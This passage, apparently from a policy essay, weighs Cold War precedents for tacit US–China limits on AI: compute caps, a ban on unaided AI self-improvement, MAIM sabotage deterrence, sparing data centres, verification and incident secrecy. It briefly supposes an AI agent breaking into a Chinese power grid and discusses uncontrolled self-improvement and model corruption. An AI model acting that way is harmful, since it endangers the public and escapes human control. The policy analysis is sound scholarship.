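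Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this line. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. An officer with only minutes to decide might also breach the line less obviously, by approving whatever an AI system recommended, and no outsider could tell this from a considered judgement. Washington and Beijing will probably keep to the line, but mostly because neither wants to cross it.

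A compute threshold would cap the computation a developer could use to train one model, perhaps at a round number such as 10^26 operations. Negotiators often settle on round numbers, but this one would not correspond to any change in what AI can do. The cap would also become less restrictive as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would originally have needed eight times the cap.

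*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary the American think tank R Street published just before the May 2026 summit, argues that Washington should talk but sign nothing. R Street would accept crisis channels and voluntary norms but no enforceable limits. It argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which the great powers limited in 1922. Japan left that system in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. R Street also cites the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which Moscow secretly violated.

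The naval example does not quite fit a compute cap, because governments could count tonnage and the treaty still failed. The biological example fits better, because a breach of a compute cap might also stay hidden. Neither example is strong evidence against an unspoken limit, because a government can drop such a limit as soon as its rival does, if it learns of the breach in time.

A ban on AI systems developing their successors unaided would address a more direct danger, a rapid cycle of improvement that people could not follow or stop. But "unaided" is hard to define. AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues note, and a company could satisfy the rule by having one employee approve each step. Nobody outside the company would know how carefully the employee had checked the work. This ban might matter more than the other limits, including the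 clearest one, which requires the least, but it is also the hardest to verify.

The two governments would also have to want such limits. In a mathematical model from RAND, a country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefit of being first against perceived risks, such as losing control of AI. American officials have mostly favoured speed. Bessent said on 8 September 2026, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The center proposes that the two governments define what kind of "genuine security threat" would lead them to slow down. Agreeing on that definition would be easier than agreeing on a cap, because neither side would have to give anything up yet.

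### Sparing data centres or threatening them

During the Korean War, the Americans did not bomb Manchuria and the communist side did not bomb Japan. The closest counterpart in AI would be for each government to leave the other's AI data centres alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed nearly the opposite. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

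Under MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, no state would try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate, from launching cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the supply of chips.

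Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that threats of sabotage are likely anyway, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They are probably right that a frightened government would consider sabotage, but it is less clear that the threat would keep the peace.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that would be obvious. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to work earlier, before a rival's AI project succeeds. A government would have to discover the project, judge how close it was to success, and decide when ordinary competition had become a bid for dominance, although no clear line separates the two. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

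Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that mutual threats would slow AI development on both sides. But they argue that MAIM would become more dangerous if companies learned to protect their systems from hackers and saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government that fired them at a data centre would risk nuclear war.

The same nuclear logic can also make some targets off-limits. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A rule against bombing data centres would be clear and would benefit both countries. A rule against hacking them would be much weaker, because an intruder who copies files could later damage them, and the owner may never find him. Even the rule against bombing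 might break down in a war over Taiwan if the two armies relied on those data centres to fight.

A deeper problem is that a country that spares its rival's data centre must trust the rival not to misuse what it produces. The fighter planes in Manchuria could prolong the Korean War but not threaten the survival of the United States. A Chinese leader who believed an American data centre was about to produce a decisive advantage would have far less reason to spare it.

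Myerson's two-stage game helps show why. A player who cheated gained 2 at once but lost 3 later, when the other player stopped cooperating. Suppose there is also a chance *p* that cheating makes the cheater too strong to punish. The expected later loss falls to 3(1 − *p*), so cheating brings a net gain if *p* is above one third.

### Promising not to use a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call this the power shift problem. A public promise would put Washington's reputation at stake, but a country strong enough to dominate the world might not care about its reputation. Spending money to show good faith would prove little, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked while it gained strength. American intentions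 could also change with a new president, or with the experience of having so much power.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would get back only if it kept its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and such an arrangement has little precedent. Developers could also try to build AI that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty. But rivals would need proof that every powerful system they knew about had this limit, and that there were no secret systems. Engineers do not yet know how to make AI refuse such requests reliably.

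These measures would probably not reassure a government that was certain of both American superiority and American hostility, but Beijing is unlikely to be so certain. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent.

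An example with invented numbers shows why doubt helps. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States gets it first if it can, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it against them. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If they would attack above 10 per cent, lowering their estimate of the chance that Washington would use the advantage against them to 30 per cent would cut the combined risk to 7.5 per cent and prevent the attack.

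Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a broader mix of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on resilience. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it. Resilience has an advantage over promises because a country that could withstand an AI-enabled attack would depend less on its rival's good intentions.

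### Watching from outside

The United States and China can photograph each other's data centres by satellite without permission. A large AI training site is hard to hide because it has huge halls, cooling equipment and grid connections. Its power supply also indicates roughly how many chips it can run. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a 150-megawatt site could run about 100,000.

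But nobody could tell from this whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a photograph doesn't show a model's abilities or safeguards. Analysts had a similar problem during the Cold War when they could count missiles but not the warheads inside them. AI is also harder to monitor because a trained model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that someone can copy and run elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, say that such copying has no direct nuclear parallel. They also note that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to detect.

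R Street argues that a research programme that complied with an AI treaty would look the same as one that broke it. Baker, also in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if governments concentrated on chips and prepared their methods early. They disagree partly about what a rule would cover. In Myerson's game, restraint is the better choice only if the other player notices cheating at least two times in three. Satellites might meet that standard for a huge new data centre but could not for a change in software.

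Joint research on verification could help each side check more of what the other does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares research areas by the risk that joint work would leak secrets, advance harmful abilities or let a partner plant a flaw, and finds verification among the more suitable. One precedent it cites is the Open Skies Treaty, a later version of Eisenhower's rejected proposal. Under the treaty, countries flew unarmed planes with agreed sensors over one another's territory.

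Tolerated observation meets most of the conditions. Both countries have satellites, would lose by attacking the other's, and have decades of practice in leaving them alone. The main danger is that pictures of a data centre could also help a rival attack it, which would matter more if either government adopted MAIM.

### Spheres of influence

Chips seem the best basis for a sphere of influence in AI, because a few companies and countries dominate the supply of advanced ones. Washington could in principle decide who received them and expect Beijing to stay out of the countries it supplied. But chips and computing power cross borders far more easily than Soviet tanks did. He and Heeks report that Washington believed DeepSeek had relied on advanced American chips despite the export controls. Suspected routes included earlier purchases, shell companies and rented access to data centres abroad.

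Third countries also have little wish to join either side. South-east Asian governments have hedged between the two powers when choosing mobile network equipment, and ASEAN, their regional association, seeks to cooperate with both on AI. Even Japan and South Korea, both US allies, have been reluctant to support all US export controls. An adviser to South Korea's president wants the country to build its own "sovereign AI" and promotes this approach to other countries wary of both powers. The Soviet Union could use its army to keep Hungary in its sphere, but neither the United States nor China could reasonably use force to stop Malaysia from buying the other's AI.

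Even a narrower rule, requiring each power only to leave the other's domestic AI industry alone, would conflict with American export controls, which already target China's AI industry. Factories in Taiwan also make most of the most advanced chips, so the two powers would have to agree on whose sphere includes the territory they are most likely to fight over. No version of a sphere looks workable while these disputes last.

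### Public silence and private warning

Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea partly because publicity might have forced it to retaliate. Silence could also help after an AI accident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese electricity network and the public found out, Chinese leaders might have to respond before they knew what had happened. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* adds that governments would have little time to tell a malfunction from an attack because AI works so fast.

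In Korea, however, both governments knew whose pilots were flying. After an AI accident, the injured government may not know who was responsible, and its rival may be the only one able to explain what happened. The faulty system may also be running in many other places, so if the two governments said nothing to each other, they could fail to prevent a second accident.

Public discretion is therefore the useful part of the Korean example, but only with a prompt private warning. The American and Soviet navies did something similar when their officers discussed breaches in closed annual meetings. Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, studied incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation and recommends that AI developers decide beforehand which events are reportable. This would leave a company less room to argue afterwards that its accident was too minor to report.

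Even temporary secrecy would be difficult. In Korea, soldiers and officials kept the secret, but a company's staff, its customers and the victims might all know about an AI accident. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, found from early nuclear history that secrecy can damage decision-making inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. People who depend on a hospital's computers also have a right to know if those computers are unsafe. The two governments could probably carry over no more of the Korean practice than a short delay in telling the public while they established whether an incident was an attack.

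### Learning fast enough

Washington and Moscow took eight years, and a dispute over a submarine base, to define which naval facilities the Cuba understanding forbade. AI companies may release several generations of models before the US and Chinese governments agree on what makes a model dangerous. Hatz suggests that even the most relevant nuclear analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

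The speed of technical change matters less for rules about conduct. The 1972 naval code outlasted many of the ships that first sailed under it because captains could apply it to new ones. Similarly, a rule that each side should quickly report when its AI systems enter the other's networks would not depend on a particular kind of model, whereas a cap on computation would need constant revision.

Private companies are a harder problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between two main actors, the United States and China. But American companies make many of the most important decisions themselves, yet Beijing may not see them as independent. Patell and Guest cite research finding that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers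 treated the private company's achievement as an extension of American state power.

A careless company could therefore break a rule that the president wanted to keep, much as Clay nearly did in Berlin. Kennedy could order Clay to stop, but a president would need legal powers to control a company's experiments. Each government would also need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and act on their findings. Without them, according to Asia Society, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

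Rivals can sometimes share safety methods before a crisis forces them to. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the devices were simple enough to describe without exposing weapons secrets. Many AI safety methods are more complicated, and some make models perform better, so sharing them could help a competitor.

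CNAS argues that Washington should extend its AI lead as far as it can, because near-equality with an uncooperative China would probably set off a race to the bottom in standards. Stafford and colleagues, in a modelling study that Hatz reviews, also found closely matched competitors especially dangerous. But there is some evidence against this advice from the Cold War. Moscow tolerated spy satellites once it had its own, and Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A large lead might let Washington insist on better standards, but it would also give Washington less reason to accept limits on itself.

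Xiao favours small steps over a grand bargain. These include exchanges on how to test AI, shared definitions, and joint or parallel exercises in handling failures that look like attacks. Such exercises could teach officials some of what Washington and Moscow learned from real crises. They would be more useful if company engineers took part, since engineers may be the first to notice a real incident. R Street, though otherwise wary of where US–China talks on AI might lead, complains that Beijing has sent diplomats and Washington has put the Treasury in charge.
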